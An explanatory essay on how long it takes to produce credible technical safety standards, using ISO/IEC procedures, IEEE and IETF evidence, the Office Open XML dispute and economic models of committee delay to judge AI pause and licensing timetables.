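# How quickly credible technical safety standards can be produced

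## What a safety standard is and how to measure the time it takes

A technical safety standard is a document that sets out what people who make or run something hazardous should do, measure or achieve so that it does not cause harm. Such standards exist for boilers, toasters and face masks, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Proposals to pause, limit or license the most capable AI systems depend heavily on them, because a pause needs a condition for ending and a licence needs terms. Somebody has to write these in a form that a laboratory can follow and an outsider can check. If the writing takes far longer than a proposal allows, the proposal will not work as planned.

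The best-known timetable comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. On 22 March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols and put them into practice, with outside experts auditing the result. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents, but did not say how long the rules in those fields had taken to write. The recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s, when biologists postponed certain experiments until they had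 guidelines, is a closer match.

The letter had more than 30,000 signatories by September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but nobody paused. Brakel (2023), in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, reported that no company had developed the shared protocols. This tells us little about whether six months would have been enough, because the pause meant for writing them never began. Brakel instead asked governments for standards, independent audits before release and licences for large training runs. He also proposed a new global agency to advise on safety standards, with a blueprint ready for a second summit in May 2024, about six months after the first.

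Later proposals have the same dependence. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and many would use test results to decide whether a developer may continue. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, even though the people proposing them broadly agree about the danger. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would let a network of government institutes halt development if the risks are "unacceptable", a term that someone would still have to define. The Next Web reported that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to AI capability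 and show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

### Standards, and documents that look like them

The time it takes to produce a standard can differ by years depending on whether "standard" is defined strictly or loosely. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi use the strict definition from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Under this definition, a standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, is based on consensus, and is approved by a recognised body. They set aside Büthe and Mattli's wider definition, which includes any rules by which an expert body prescribes, in law or only in fact, the quality or performance of a product or practice. Under the wider definition, a benchmark from an industry consortium becomes a standard once enough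 companies use it, whereas the strict definition would still require consensus and a recognised body's approval.

The strict sense is the right one for judging pause and licensing proposals, because these involve *agreed* limits. Five companies may well be able to write a document in a month, but that would not show how quickly a standard can be agreed.

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a technical regulation as a document with which compliance is mandatory and a standard as one with which it is not. The agreement also covers documents that are not based on consensus, so a trade lawyer may accept as a standard something that an ISO delegate would not. Roberts and Ziosi point out that lawmakers can turn a voluntary standard into a legal obligation by citing it in legislation, without any change to its text.

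Three other kinds of document get mixed up with standards:

- A **guideline** gives advice. Standards bodies publish guidelines too, such as ISO/IEC 23894 on managing AI risk, so the publisher's name does not settle the matter. The practical difference is that a reader can take some of the advice, leave the rest, and not have failed anything.
- A **framework** arranges a subject: which risks to consider, in what order, and who should be responsible. It usually leaves the actual limits to the user. Several developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have published frameworks of their own, and these bind nobody else.
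- A **code of practice** is a set of commitments drafted by a convened group, usually without the ballots of a standards body. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models. ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, describes it as a bridge until formal standards are available.

All of these can be useful, and any of them can appear sooner than a standard. Much of the time saved is time a standards body would have spent getting people outside the drafting group to agree.

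### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national bodies, one for each country. These bodies nominate experts from companies, universities, ministries and consumer groups to write the drafts. ISO and IEC handle AI in a joint committee, where each country has one vote under their common rules (ISO/IEC, 2026). Outside organisations can take part as liaisons. They have no vote, but at committee level their comments are treated the same as a country's.

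CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, again with national members. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards to support the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association whose working groups draw on individual engineers and companies rather than countries. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government agency that develops measurement methods and sends experts to other bodies' committees. It also publishes frameworks under its own name, so a NIST document is not necessarily a consensus standard.

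Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on which organisations propose a given standard or help to draft it, and no public dataset on who adopts it. They used interviews partly for that reason.

### Rules for running an organisation, and methods for measuring a thing

Two kinds of standard matter especially for AI, and evidence about the speed of one does not carry over to the other.

A management-system standard tells an organisation how to run its processes. A familiar example is ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, which requires a firm to set quality objectives, keep records, deal with complaints and correct its mistakes. It does not specify how good the product has to be, so a firm that makes mediocre products can be certified if those are what its customers ordered and it makes them in a controlled and documented way.

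A test method is a standard procedure for measuring a property, and different laboratories should get the same result when they follow it. For example, laboratories use one to measure a sunscreen's sun protection factor. They spread a fixed amount of the product on volunteers' skin, apply ultraviolet light, and compare the dose that reddens protected skin with the dose that reddens bare skin. If protected skin takes 30 times the dose to redden, the factor is 30. If a second laboratory gets 12 for the same product, either one of the laboratories made a mistake or the method is faulty.

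AI already has a management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to ICC, an organisation has to show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, document its data properly and communicate clearly with partners and customers, and independent auditors can verify this. The standard doesn't limit what a model may be capable of, and an organisation could comply in full and still have no reliable way to measure whether its model would help someone build a weapon. The time ISO/IEC 42001 took is therefore fair evidence of how fast committees can agree on good management, but poor evidence of how fast anyone can produce a dependable test of a dangerous capability, because that work includes experiments that can fail.

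### Three tests of credibility

Anyone can quickly write a document and call it a safety standard, so the time it takes to produce one is only meaningful if we specify what the document must achieve. A credible standard has technically sound content, comes from an open and balanced process, and allows independent parties to check who complies.

A standard is technically sound if following it lowers the risk, and if its measurements track the danger and give the same results whoever carries them out. Procedure cannot guarantee this, since a committee can agree unanimously on a test that measures the wrong thing. Technical soundness has been the weak point for AI. In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues found that nobody yet knew how to make evaluations of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a test's prompts could shift the scores significantly, and no one can anticipate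 every way in which a system might cause harm. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's judgement that evaluations could not yet be used to certify a system as safe.

For openness and balance there is a ready-made yardstick. In November 2000 a WTO committee adopted six principles for international standards, which the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) reproduces in full:

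1. Transparency: the body announces new work early, leaves adequate time for written comments and takes them into account, and publishes the result promptly.
2. Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage, from the first proposal to the vote.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
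4. Effectiveness and relevance: the standard responds to regulatory needs and to science and, where possible, sets a performance to reach instead of a design to copy.
5. Coherence: the body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of others.
6. Development dimension: poorer countries get practical help to participate.

On this approach, whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, not on the name of the body. Weiss (2016) stresses this point in an article for ASTM International, a standards body that stands to benefit from it because its members are individuals and organisations, not countries. The six principles were meant to keep standards from obstructing trade. A standard could satisfy all of them and do nothing for safety, so an open process is not enough to show that a standard is sound.

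Much of the delay in standards work comes from seeking consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important interest. Consensus need not be unanimous. A lone delegate who dislikes the wording cannot hold up a standard indefinitely, but the manufacturers as a group, or the consumer organisations, can if they keep pressing a serious objection that nobody has answered. ISO/IEC treat the resolution of substantial objections as a necessary condition for an international standard. Their rules call for both speedy work and sufficient time to negotiate significant technical disagreements, but give no formula for trading one against the other.

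Some of the delay that openness adds can be measured. Standards bodies that accept the code of good practice in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* must allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft. They may shorten the period where urgent problems of safety, health or environment arise "or threaten to arise". That wording seems broad enough to cover an AI safety standard, if the standards body could persuade others that the threat was real.

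The last test is whether someone independent can tell who complies. Checking this is called conformity assessment, and it covers sampling, testing, inspection, certification and the accreditation of certifiers. A cheaper option is for the supplier to declare in writing that the product conforms. According to the WTO committee's notes, this option often depends on adequate market surveillance, substantial penalties for false declarations, and suitable regulation and liability law. The wording of the standard also matters, because an auditor can check compliance with a numerical requirement that comes with a measurement method, but not with a duty to "take appropriate care".

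Existing documents often pass one test and fail another. ISO/IEC 42001 came out of a consensus process and auditors can check compliance with it, but it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company's own safety framework may contain excellent science, but outsiders had no part in choosing it and cannot verify it.

### Four dates

Even with a credible standard in hand, "how long did it take?" has several honest answers. Four dates are enough to keep them apart:

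- **Request**: someone with the authority to set the work going, or a public need for the result, formally asks for it.
- **First full draft**: a complete text exists that others can comment on.
- **Publication**: the body issues the approved document.
- **First effect**: the standard gains legal force, or an independent party first checks someone's compliance with it.

In an invented example, a ministry responds to a run of house fires by asking its national standards body in January 2020 for a standard on automatic cut-offs in portable heaters. The body decides in July 2020 to take on the work. Its committee argues about the scope, spends eight months having several laboratories run the same test to see whether their results match, and circulates a first full draft in April 2022. The body publishes the standard in January 2023, and a law requiring every new heater to meet it starts to apply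 in January 2024.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First full draft | Publication | 9 months |
| Decision to start, leaving out the laboratory comparison | Publication | 22 months |
| Decision to start | Publication | 30 months |
| Request | Publication | 3 years |
| Request | First effect | 4 years |

The committee's chair can truthfully say that the heater standard took nine months, while the fire brigade can say it took four years. The four-year figure is the one that matters to people living near a shop that still sells the old design.

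The middle rows are realistic. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a standard is "under preparation" from the decision to develop it until its adoption, which excludes the wait between request and decision and everything after adoption. ISO/IEC cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, a limit that can be extended by up to a year, but they do not count time spent on comparisons between laboratories. They also do not count the optional preliminary stage, in which a committee may spend up to 24 months, with no target dates, studying a technology that is not yet mature enough for a standard. For a field like AI, those two exclusions could leave out most of the difficult work.

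The request date is the least reliable of the four. A ministry sometimes requests a standard after a trade association has already finished a draft, so the time from request to publication looks short because it excludes years of drafting. Recording the draft's date separately reveals these cases, because the draft is older than the request.

The 2023 letter was more ambitious than a call to write a standard in six months. Its signatories wanted protocols in use and under outside audit before training resumed, so the six months covers the longest interval in the table, from request to first effect. They wrote "at least", so six months was a minimum, not a forecast. The letter has only one of the four dates, the request of 22 March 2023.

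## The stages of a formal standard and the least time each takes

An international standard from ISO or IEC goes through six stages: proposal, preparation, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives sets out the rules for each stage and is the first to give both organisations the same procedures. Aligning the rulebooks removed more than half of the text, according to *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), a circular from ISO's Technical Management Board. The new rules show how quickly a standard could be produced, but no standard has yet had time to complete all six stages under them, so the evidence on actual times comes from earlier years.

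### From proposal to publication

A standard begins with a formal proposal for new work, which can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, some liaison organisations, or the management of ISO or IEC. Governments are not among these, so a ministry that wants a standard has to persuade one of them to propose it.

The committee has 12 weeks to vote on the proposal, or eight if its chair shortens the ballot. Only participating members vote. These are the countries that have committed to work on the committee and vote on its drafts. Two-thirds of those voting must agree, and at least four of them must also nominate experts to do the work, or five in a committee with 17 or more participating members. If too few members nominate experts, the proposal fails even if it has enough votes, though the proposer can ask for four more weeks to find volunteers.

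In the preparatory stage, the experts form a working group or join an existing one, and write a working draft. This stage has no time limit of its own and lasts until the group agrees on a text.

At the committee stage, countries are meant to settle their technical disagreements. The secretariat circulates a committee draft for eight weeks, which the chair can extend to 16, and countries comment on it but don't vote. Of the four dates, this usually marks the first full draft, because earlier versions stay inside the working group. The committee has to respond to every comment. Its chair then judges whether there is consensus and, if in doubt, may rely on a two-thirds vote. Under the 2026 rules, the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection from an important interest, but if they fail they may record it and carry on.

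At the enquiry stage, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. When only participating members vote, the limit on votes against is the stricter condition. If 30 of them vote, 20 votes in favour satisfy the two-thirds rule, but the ten against are a third of the total, so the draft fails. It would need 23 in favour. If ten national bodies from outside the committee also vote in favour, the ten votes against are a quarter of the 40 cast, and the draft passes.

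A draft that passes without needing technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, and the national bodies vote on a final draft for six weeks under the same two conditions. Nobody can make technical changes after that. The central office then has up to six weeks to publish.

### Six months at the least, two years by default

These periods add up to two totals, in weeks, one for the shortest path and one for the default path. The shortest path uses the eight-week proposal ballot and skips the committee stage and the final vote. The default path uses each normal ballot once and all the time the rules allow for handling documents between ballots.

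| Step | Shortest path | Default path |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal ballot | 8 | 12 |
| Reporting the result | 0 | 6 |
| Comments on the committee draft | 0 | 8 |
| Compiling the comments | 0 | 4 |
| Preparing the enquiry draft | 0 | 16 |
| Enquiry vote | 12 | 12 |
| Preparing the final text | 0 | 16 |
| Circulating the final draft | 0 | 12 |
| Final vote | 0 | 6 |
| Publication | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **26** | **98** |

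Neither total includes time for writing the working draft or for repeating any step. If a committee meets to discuss its draft and cannot agree, the secretariat has 12 weeks to send out another draft, countries have at least eight weeks to comment, and compiling the comments can take four more. One failed meeting can therefore add 24 weeks. A revised enquiry draft requires another eight-week vote.

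The 26-week path also depends on conditions that will seldom hold for a disputed subject. The proposer must arrive with a finished draft, the experts must already agree on it, and the national bodies must approve it without asking for a technical change. ISO/IEC tell committees not to skip the committee stage if doing so could compromise consensus or quality. The 26 weeks therefore cover only the ratification of an existing agreement. They would also take up the entire six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, leaving no time for laboratories to apply the protocols or for auditors to check them.

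Standard Norge's *Komitéarbeid* (2025), training material from Norway's national standards body, gives "down to 9 months" as ISO's shortest path. It includes eight weeks for translation before the enquiry vote and uses 12 weeks as the default for the proposal ballot, which together raise the total from 26 weeks to 38, just under nine months.

Countries spend only 38 of the default path's 98 weeks commenting and voting. The other 60 weeks are the maximum allowed for work by secretaries, editors and the central office, such as the 16 weeks for preparing a final text. A well-staffed secretariat could save most of that time without reducing anyone's chance to comment or vote, and I expect this is the easiest way to speed up the process.

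### How long a project may run

The 36-month limit runs from when the committee accepts the proposal to when the project reaches the approval stage, so a standard can take more than three years from proposal to publication. If a project has not reached the enquiry stage by six months before its limit, the central office cancels it.

A standard takes about six years and eight months if the committee uses all the time the rules allow. The committee spends 24 months studying the subject in the preliminary stage, 12 weeks on the proposal ballot, and 48 months, including the one-year extension, reaching the approval stage. Circulating the final draft, voting on it and publishing it take another 24 weeks.

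The official count stops during comparisons between laboratories, so the time they take is additional. This pause is sensible, since a deadline would tempt a committee to publish a method before knowing whether it works. But it makes the official duration least informative for test methods.

### What ISO's averages leave out

ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 19* (2003) reported that standards published in 2002 had taken an average of 3.6 years. That is well above the default path's 98 weeks, and it appears to be the latest average ISO has published. ISO's later goals are not numerical. ISO (2021) promised timely delivery and faster processes for urgent needs. In October 2025 ISO's council approved definitions of success, reproduced in ISO (2026), under which committees will assess timeliness qualitatively and compare the result with market analysis.

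For more recent years, dividing the number of ISO projects under way by the number that finish or start each year gives a rough estimate of how long a project takes. At the end of 2023 ISO's committees had 4,104 projects under way, according to ISO (2024), and during that year they registered 1,879 new ones and published 1,465 documents. Dividing by the publications gives 2.8 years per project, and dividing by the new registrations gives 2.2. The calculation is exact only if the number of active projects is stable, and it has probably grown, since the June 2026 circular's figures imply about 4,800. The count also mixes new standards with revisions and shorter documents, so a first standard on an unfamiliar subject probably takes longer than two to three years.

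Even the 3.6 years for 2002 was reported with the caveat that some committees had exceeded the maximum time, had their projects cancelled, and then revived them at a later stage. This can distort an average considerably. In a hypothetical case, ten projects start on the same day. Six produce a standard after three years, and ISO cancels the other four after five years. The average for published standards is three years, although four projects have produced nothing.

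Now suppose that committees re-register two of the cancelled projects and publish each a year later. Each standard took six years in total, but the database records only one year. Cancelling and re-registering the projects therefore makes ISO look faster, because the recorded average for the eight published standards falls to 2.5 years while the true average is 3.75.

Stricter deadlines also lower the average development time, even if nobody works faster, because they remove the slowest projects. From September 2003 ISO cancelled projects that had not reached publication after five years, rather than seven as before. ISO also attributed much of the improvement by 2002 to committees starting with more mature documents, so some of the work may have moved to before the official start of the project. For planning a pause, a better measure would be the share of all projects started in a given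 year that had produced a standard after one, two, three and more years.

### Where the time goes

ISO's planning targets suggest that committees save time mainly before the enquiry vote. In 2003 ISO introduced an accelerated track of 24 months alongside a default of 36 and a longer track of 48. The accelerated track allowed six months to reach the enquiry draft and the default allowed 18, but both then allowed 18 months from that draft to publication. In a later ISO planning chart, the 24-month and 36-month tracks both leave 12 months after the start of the enquiry stage, so they differ only in how long the committee has to prepare the draft.

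The number of projects in progress is consistent with this. At the end of 2023, 1,714 projects were at the enquiry or approval stage, compared with 1,465 publications that year, which implies that these stages take a little over a year. A committee that starts with an excellent draft should therefore still expect them to take about a year under the usual arrangements, unless it can skip the final vote.

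Much of the waiting comes from how the work is organised rather than from technical difficulty. A presentation attached to the 2003 circular listed weak project management by secretariats, poor communication between secretariats and chairs, and the "waiting for the next meeting" syndrome. Most experts also do this work alongside another job. Standard Norge estimates that taking part in an international committee or working group takes more than 100 hours a year, plus travel. At 100 hours a year, three years of work would fit into less than eight 40-hour weeks. Paying experts to work full-time could therefore shorten the drafting considerably, though it would do less to shorten the time countries need to consult people at home.

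### Quicker documents and what they give up

Committees that cannot wait for a full standard have several alternatives. The times below are the minimum for balloting and exclude drafting and publication.

| Route | Least voting time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full international standard | 20 weeks | Nothing |
| Adoption of an existing document | 16 weeks | Most of the chance to change the text |
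| Technical Specification | 16 weeks | The vote of all national bodies |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | 8 weeks | The vote of all national bodies and the two-thirds majority |
| Workshop agreement | No national ballot | Approval by countries |

A **Technical Specification** suits a subject that is still developing, or a draft that failed to win enough support as a full standard. It needs the usual proposal ballot and then an eight-week vote, in which two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it. It can contain requirements, but ISO/IEC permit competing specifications with different technical solutions, so a regulator might have to choose between two documents on the same hazard.

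The AI committee often uses this route. In mid-2026 ISO listed about 50 of the committee's projects as under development, more than a third of them Technical Specifications. One, on the risks of generative AI, was at the committee stage. Another, on red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), had only reached the start of the preparatory stage, so the quicker route has not yet produced an agreed method for it.

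A **PAS** is meant for urgent market needs, and standards bodies used them during the COVID-19 pandemic. A simple majority of the participating members voting can start one, and a simple majority can approve it in an eight-week ballot. The committee can also adopt a document that an outside organisation has already published, in which case the chair alone can start the ballot. A group of AI laboratories with a finished safety protocol could in principle get an international vote on it within a few months. But a PAS can pass with nearly half of the votes against it, so approval is weak evidence of agreement on the limits it sets. The committee must convert a PAS into another type of document within six years, or it is withdrawn.

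**Adoption**, often called fast-track, sends an existing document directly to the enquiry vote after a four-week ballot on whether to consider it. The procedure takes 22 weeks, including up to six for publication. An outside organisation that wants to submit documents in its own right first needs recognition from the committee, which takes an additional ballot of eight weeks. Countries can approve or reject the text but can make few changes to it. If their comments show that it needs immediate changes, the adoption ends, and the document can enter the normal process only if the submitter chose that option beforehand. An earlier fast-track procedure led to the dispute over Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for office documents.

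A **workshop agreement** is written without national delegations. In the European version, as Standard Norge describes it, participants take part directly, represent particular interests, and approve the text themselves, without a public enquiry. A full European standard goes through a three-month public enquiry and a weighted vote of national members, after which countries must withdraw any conflicting national standards. A workshop agreement can be useful to the people who wrote it, but it does little to show that anyone else agrees with it.

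All of these routes shorten the time it takes to reach agreement, but not the time it takes to write a sound document or find out whether a test works.

### IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001

IEEE follows a similar sequence with different voters. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* describes six steps common to ISO, IEEE and other bodies: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and later review. Under IEEE's long-standing rules, a project authorisation lasts up to four years, after which the working group must ask for more time. The draft goes to a ballot of at least 30 days among individuals or companies that have signed up to vote. Three-quarters of them must return a ballot, and three-quarters of the votes for or against must be in favour. If the group changes the draft in response to comments, the voters get at least ten more days to review the changes.

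IEEE's formal minimum is therefore shorter than ISO's, but IEEE 7000, which gives engineers a process for dealing with ethical concerns while they design a system, still took about five years. IEEE authorised the project in 2016 and published the standard in September 2021, by which time the project had outlasted the normal life of one authorisation. The ballot periods account for very little of that time.

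ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* calls it the first global standard on AI management systems. ISO's project list gives no dates for its proposal or first committee draft, so the publication date alone doesn't show how long it took to produce. It also doesn't show when the standard first had an effect. The same list includes a separate published standard for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, so the committee had to agree on rules for auditors as well as for the organisations they audit.

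## Why agreement takes longer than the rules require

The General Transit Feed Specification (GTFS) is a data format that bus and rail operators use to publish their routes and timetables, so that any journey-planning app can read them. Its first schema, which sets out what the files contain, took about an hour to write. The Open Data Institute's *Planning and managing expectations*, a guide for people starting standards projects, calls the writing the easy part. Agreement and quality checks take up the rest of the time, and in most of the institute's case studies a standard took one to two years to develop. The institute warns that teams who rush decisions or skimp on testing are likely to produce a standard that is unfit for its purpose, or that nobody adopts.

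GTFS users can now also request and adopt changes within days, as long as they have evidence that a change is widely useful and the community has tested and approved it. Few people have reason to object to a small amendment to a format that everybody already uses. The first version of a standard is more contentious because it can determine whose product needs rebuilding.

### Holding out

Economists have modelled this kind of delay since the 1980s. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways for companies to settle on a common design: negotiating in a committee before anyone commits, or committing individually in a market, where coordination succeeds if one company moves first and the others follow. In the model, the committee is slower but more likely to end in agreement, and it does better overall even after counting the value of speed. A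 committee whose members can also commit on their own does better still.

The committee is slow because its members are in a war of attrition, in which each side holds out for its own design until the other gives up. Suppose two firms have equally good designs. Each would earn $10 million if the committee chose its rival's design and $12 million if it chose its own, and both discount future money at 10% a year. A firm that holds out for a year therefore loses about $1 million compared with conceding at once. In return, it has a chance of earning the extra $2 million if its rival gives up first. The expected gain equals the loss if the rival takes two years on average to give up. Both firms are in this position, so one of them gives up after one year on average.

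If winning is worth $16 million, the extra gain is $6 million, and it is worth holding out against a rival who would take six years on average to give up. The average wait for the first concession is now three years. In general it is (W − L) / 2rL, where W and L are the values of winning and losing and r is the yearly discount rate. Only the private stake has grown, while the designs and the committee's rules are the same. Since the designs are equally good, the wait achieves nothing, and both firms would have been better off tossing a coin on the first day.

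Delay can be useful when the designs differ. In Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, which appeared in its final form in 2012, each firm knows how good its own design is but not how good its rival's is. A firm with a better design gains more from winning, so it holds out longer, and the weaker design drops out first. A firm with a design of quality q concedes at time

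t(q) = (v/r) × [ln μ − ln K(q)]

where v = (W − L)/L measures the private stake, μ is the average quality of designs, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by designs at least as good as q. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to −(v/r) × ln(1 − q²). With the same 10% discount rate, the committee waits this long for the weaker design to drop out:

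| Quality of the weaker design | Winning worth 20% more than losing | Winning worth 60% more than losing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 11 months | 2 years 8 months |
| 0.9 | 3 years 4 months | 10 years |

Poor proposals disappear quickly. The longest waits come when both designs are excellent, which is also when the choice between them matters least.

These models describe compatibility standards, where both firms lose money until they agree. Safety standards may be different, since a firm can earn more without one. If each firm in the $16 million example also made $500,000 a year for as long as no standard existed, holding out would cost half as much and the average wait would double to six years. If instead a pause cost each firm a further $1 million a year, the wait would fall from three years to 18 months. This is a reason to start a pause before the standard is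 written, although a laboratory that had fallen behind its rivals might be happy to prolong the pause.

### Commercial conflict at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best measurement of this effect comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the standards used to run the internet. Its early members, in 1986, were mainly academic and government researchers. As the internet became a business, the share of participants from private companies rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Simcoe (2010) asked whether this shift slowed the work down in *Standard Setting Committees*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012.

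Simcoe collected the 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003, and analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. For each draft he calculated a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on the group's mailing list in the previous year that were dot-com or dot-net. A high ratio suggests that the technology is close to market and that companies have products to protect.

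Commercial groups might also be slow for other reasons, such as harder technology or an overworked chair. To separate these reasons from conflict, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the same groups publish. Those documents go through an identical process but do not carry the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial participation delays standards but not these documents, conflict is the more likely cause.

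He found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard, relative to the comparison documents. At that rate, a 30-point rise adds nearly eight months to a process that took 774 days on average. The effect was largest for the protocols closest to applications, where companies were bringing out new products. Standards with an academic or non-profit author also took about five months longer, perhaps because such authors have less to offer in a trade.

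The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, or about five months in total. When he corrected for drafts that switched between document types, it rose to 12.3 days, or about a year. Nobody assigned companies to working groups at random, and the method assumes that people don't fight over informational documents at all. The main estimates also leave out abandoned drafts, which make up more than a third of the sample and may include the worst conflicts.

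The study measures time from the first draft to the last revision, so it leaves out any argument about whether to start. Some of the delay may have been useful. In earlier versions of the paper, Simcoe found that other documents cited the slower standards more often, which could mean that those standards were better or that they were more important. The main lesson for AI is that higher stakes can add months even in a body with no national ballots, where a working group's chair decides whether there is "rough consensus". A committee on frontier AI would face very high stakes from the start, because its limits could decide which products a company may sell.

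### Office Open XML

The dispute over Office Open XML shows what can happen when a standards body uses a fast procedure for a contested document. Microsoft developed the format for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. ISO already had a standard for office documents, the Open Document Format, which Google (2007) supported and used in its own products. Governments were deciding which formats to accept, so both sides had a lot to gain from ISO's approval.

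Microsoft first took its OOXML format to Ecma International, an industry association that could submit finished standards directly to ISO and IEC, and Ecma submitted it on 20 December 2006. Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008), a transcript of a memo by the heads of ISO and IEC with the appeals attached, describes the review that followed. Countries had 30 days to point out contradictions with existing standards, and 20 of them replied. National bodies then had five months to vote, and 87 took part. When voting closed on 2 September 2007, 53% of the participating members had approved the draft, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against it, just over the permitted quarter.

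The national bodies also sent in 3,500 comments. Without duplicates, these came down to just over 1,000 separate issues (ISO, 2008). The fast-track rules provided for one meeting to resolve them, and ISO scheduled it for five days in February 2008. Delegates from 37 countries met behind closed doors in Geneva (Mara, 2008, *Standards Body Weighs Microsoft's Competing Format for Document Sharing*).

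South Africa's national body later complained that the meeting discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses to the comments. At that rate, discussing them all would have taken 77 days. The delegates instead agreed, by 29 votes to none with two abstentions, to settle the rest by voting without discussion. In the vote on the result, six were in favour, four were against and most abstained, according to Linux Magazine's *OOXML*. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS 29500 BRM meeting* praised the spirit of cooperation and counted 1,014 of the responses as resolved. Both counts can be accurate, because the delegates could resolve a response by voting on it without discussing it.

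Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. By 29 March 2008 approval among participating members had risen to 75%, and votes against had fallen to 14% of the total, so the draft passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. One of their complaints was that countries had not received the revised text before deciding. The heads of ISO and IEC called this "correct but irrelevant", since the rules required a decision on the original draft and the agreed changes. When asked, they also said that each country had judged for itself, when it voted, whether it had too much to read in too little time. NISO's *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008) reported in August that the appeals had failed and publication would go ahead.

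The fast track therefore took 20 months from submission to clearance for publication, instead of the six or so that its review and ballot periods suggest. This was still well below the 3.6-year average that ISO reported for 2002, but the 20 months exclude the time Ecma spent on the first full draft. Much of the hurry gained users nothing, because Microsoft did not plan to support the ISO version until a release of Office expected in 2010 at the earliest, according to *South Africa Appeals OOXML Adoption*, a critical commentary written while the appeal was pending.

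The effect on trust is harder to establish. South Africa told ISO and IEC that the process had harmed their reputations, and that large multinationals could influence many national bodies and outvote legitimate objections. This shows serious distrust among some members, but most of the 87 bodies that voted did not appeal, and the format's critics included companies promoting a rival. The heads of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals on procedure but accepted that South Africa had made "many valid points" for the future. A slower route was also available. Cover Pages, an archive of news about document standards, reproduced ISO's statement that if the format failed a second time, the fast track would end but Ecma could still resubmit the format under the normal rules.

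### Quicker decisions and the risk of capture

South Africa's complaint reflects a broader worry about capture, that companies will shape standards to suit themselves. Yates and Murphy, who study the history of standard-setting, point out that standards largely serve public interests, yet private bodies write most of them. Taking part is expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate that a medium to large company using standards would spend $50,000 a year on each body it joined, and they note that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 in 2003. At that price, 150 memberships would cost $7.5 million a year, far more than most consumer groups or university departments could pay.

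Slow consensus favours large companies because they can wait longer, while smaller firms often need a standard sooner and give in. Critics often object that speeding up committees would help large companies further, because outsiders would have less time to organise. But a faster procedure should be compared with consensus as it works now, including its existing bias.

Smaller drafting groups help most when they reduce the number of rival proposals. In the model above, if winning is worth 60% more than losing, reducing two rival proposals to one takes 16 months on average, while reducing five to one takes 4 years and 8 months. Removing people who have no proposal of their own saves only the time spent listening to them, and it may exclude the independent experts and consumer representatives who would notice that a test is too easy. CEN and CENELEC took this risk in 2025, when they turned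 to a small drafting group to speed up delayed AI Act standards.

A neutral chair with the power to break a deadlock can help even without knowing which design is better. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, the two sides hold out for a while, so that weak proposals drop out, and then the chair chooses at random. In the numerical example, the best time for the chair to step in is after about 17 months, for both the smaller and the larger stake. With the larger stake, two excellent designs could otherwise be deadlocked for ten years, and a random choice between them can do little harm. A government could achieve something similar by promising to choose a rule itself on a fixed date unless the industry agreed first.

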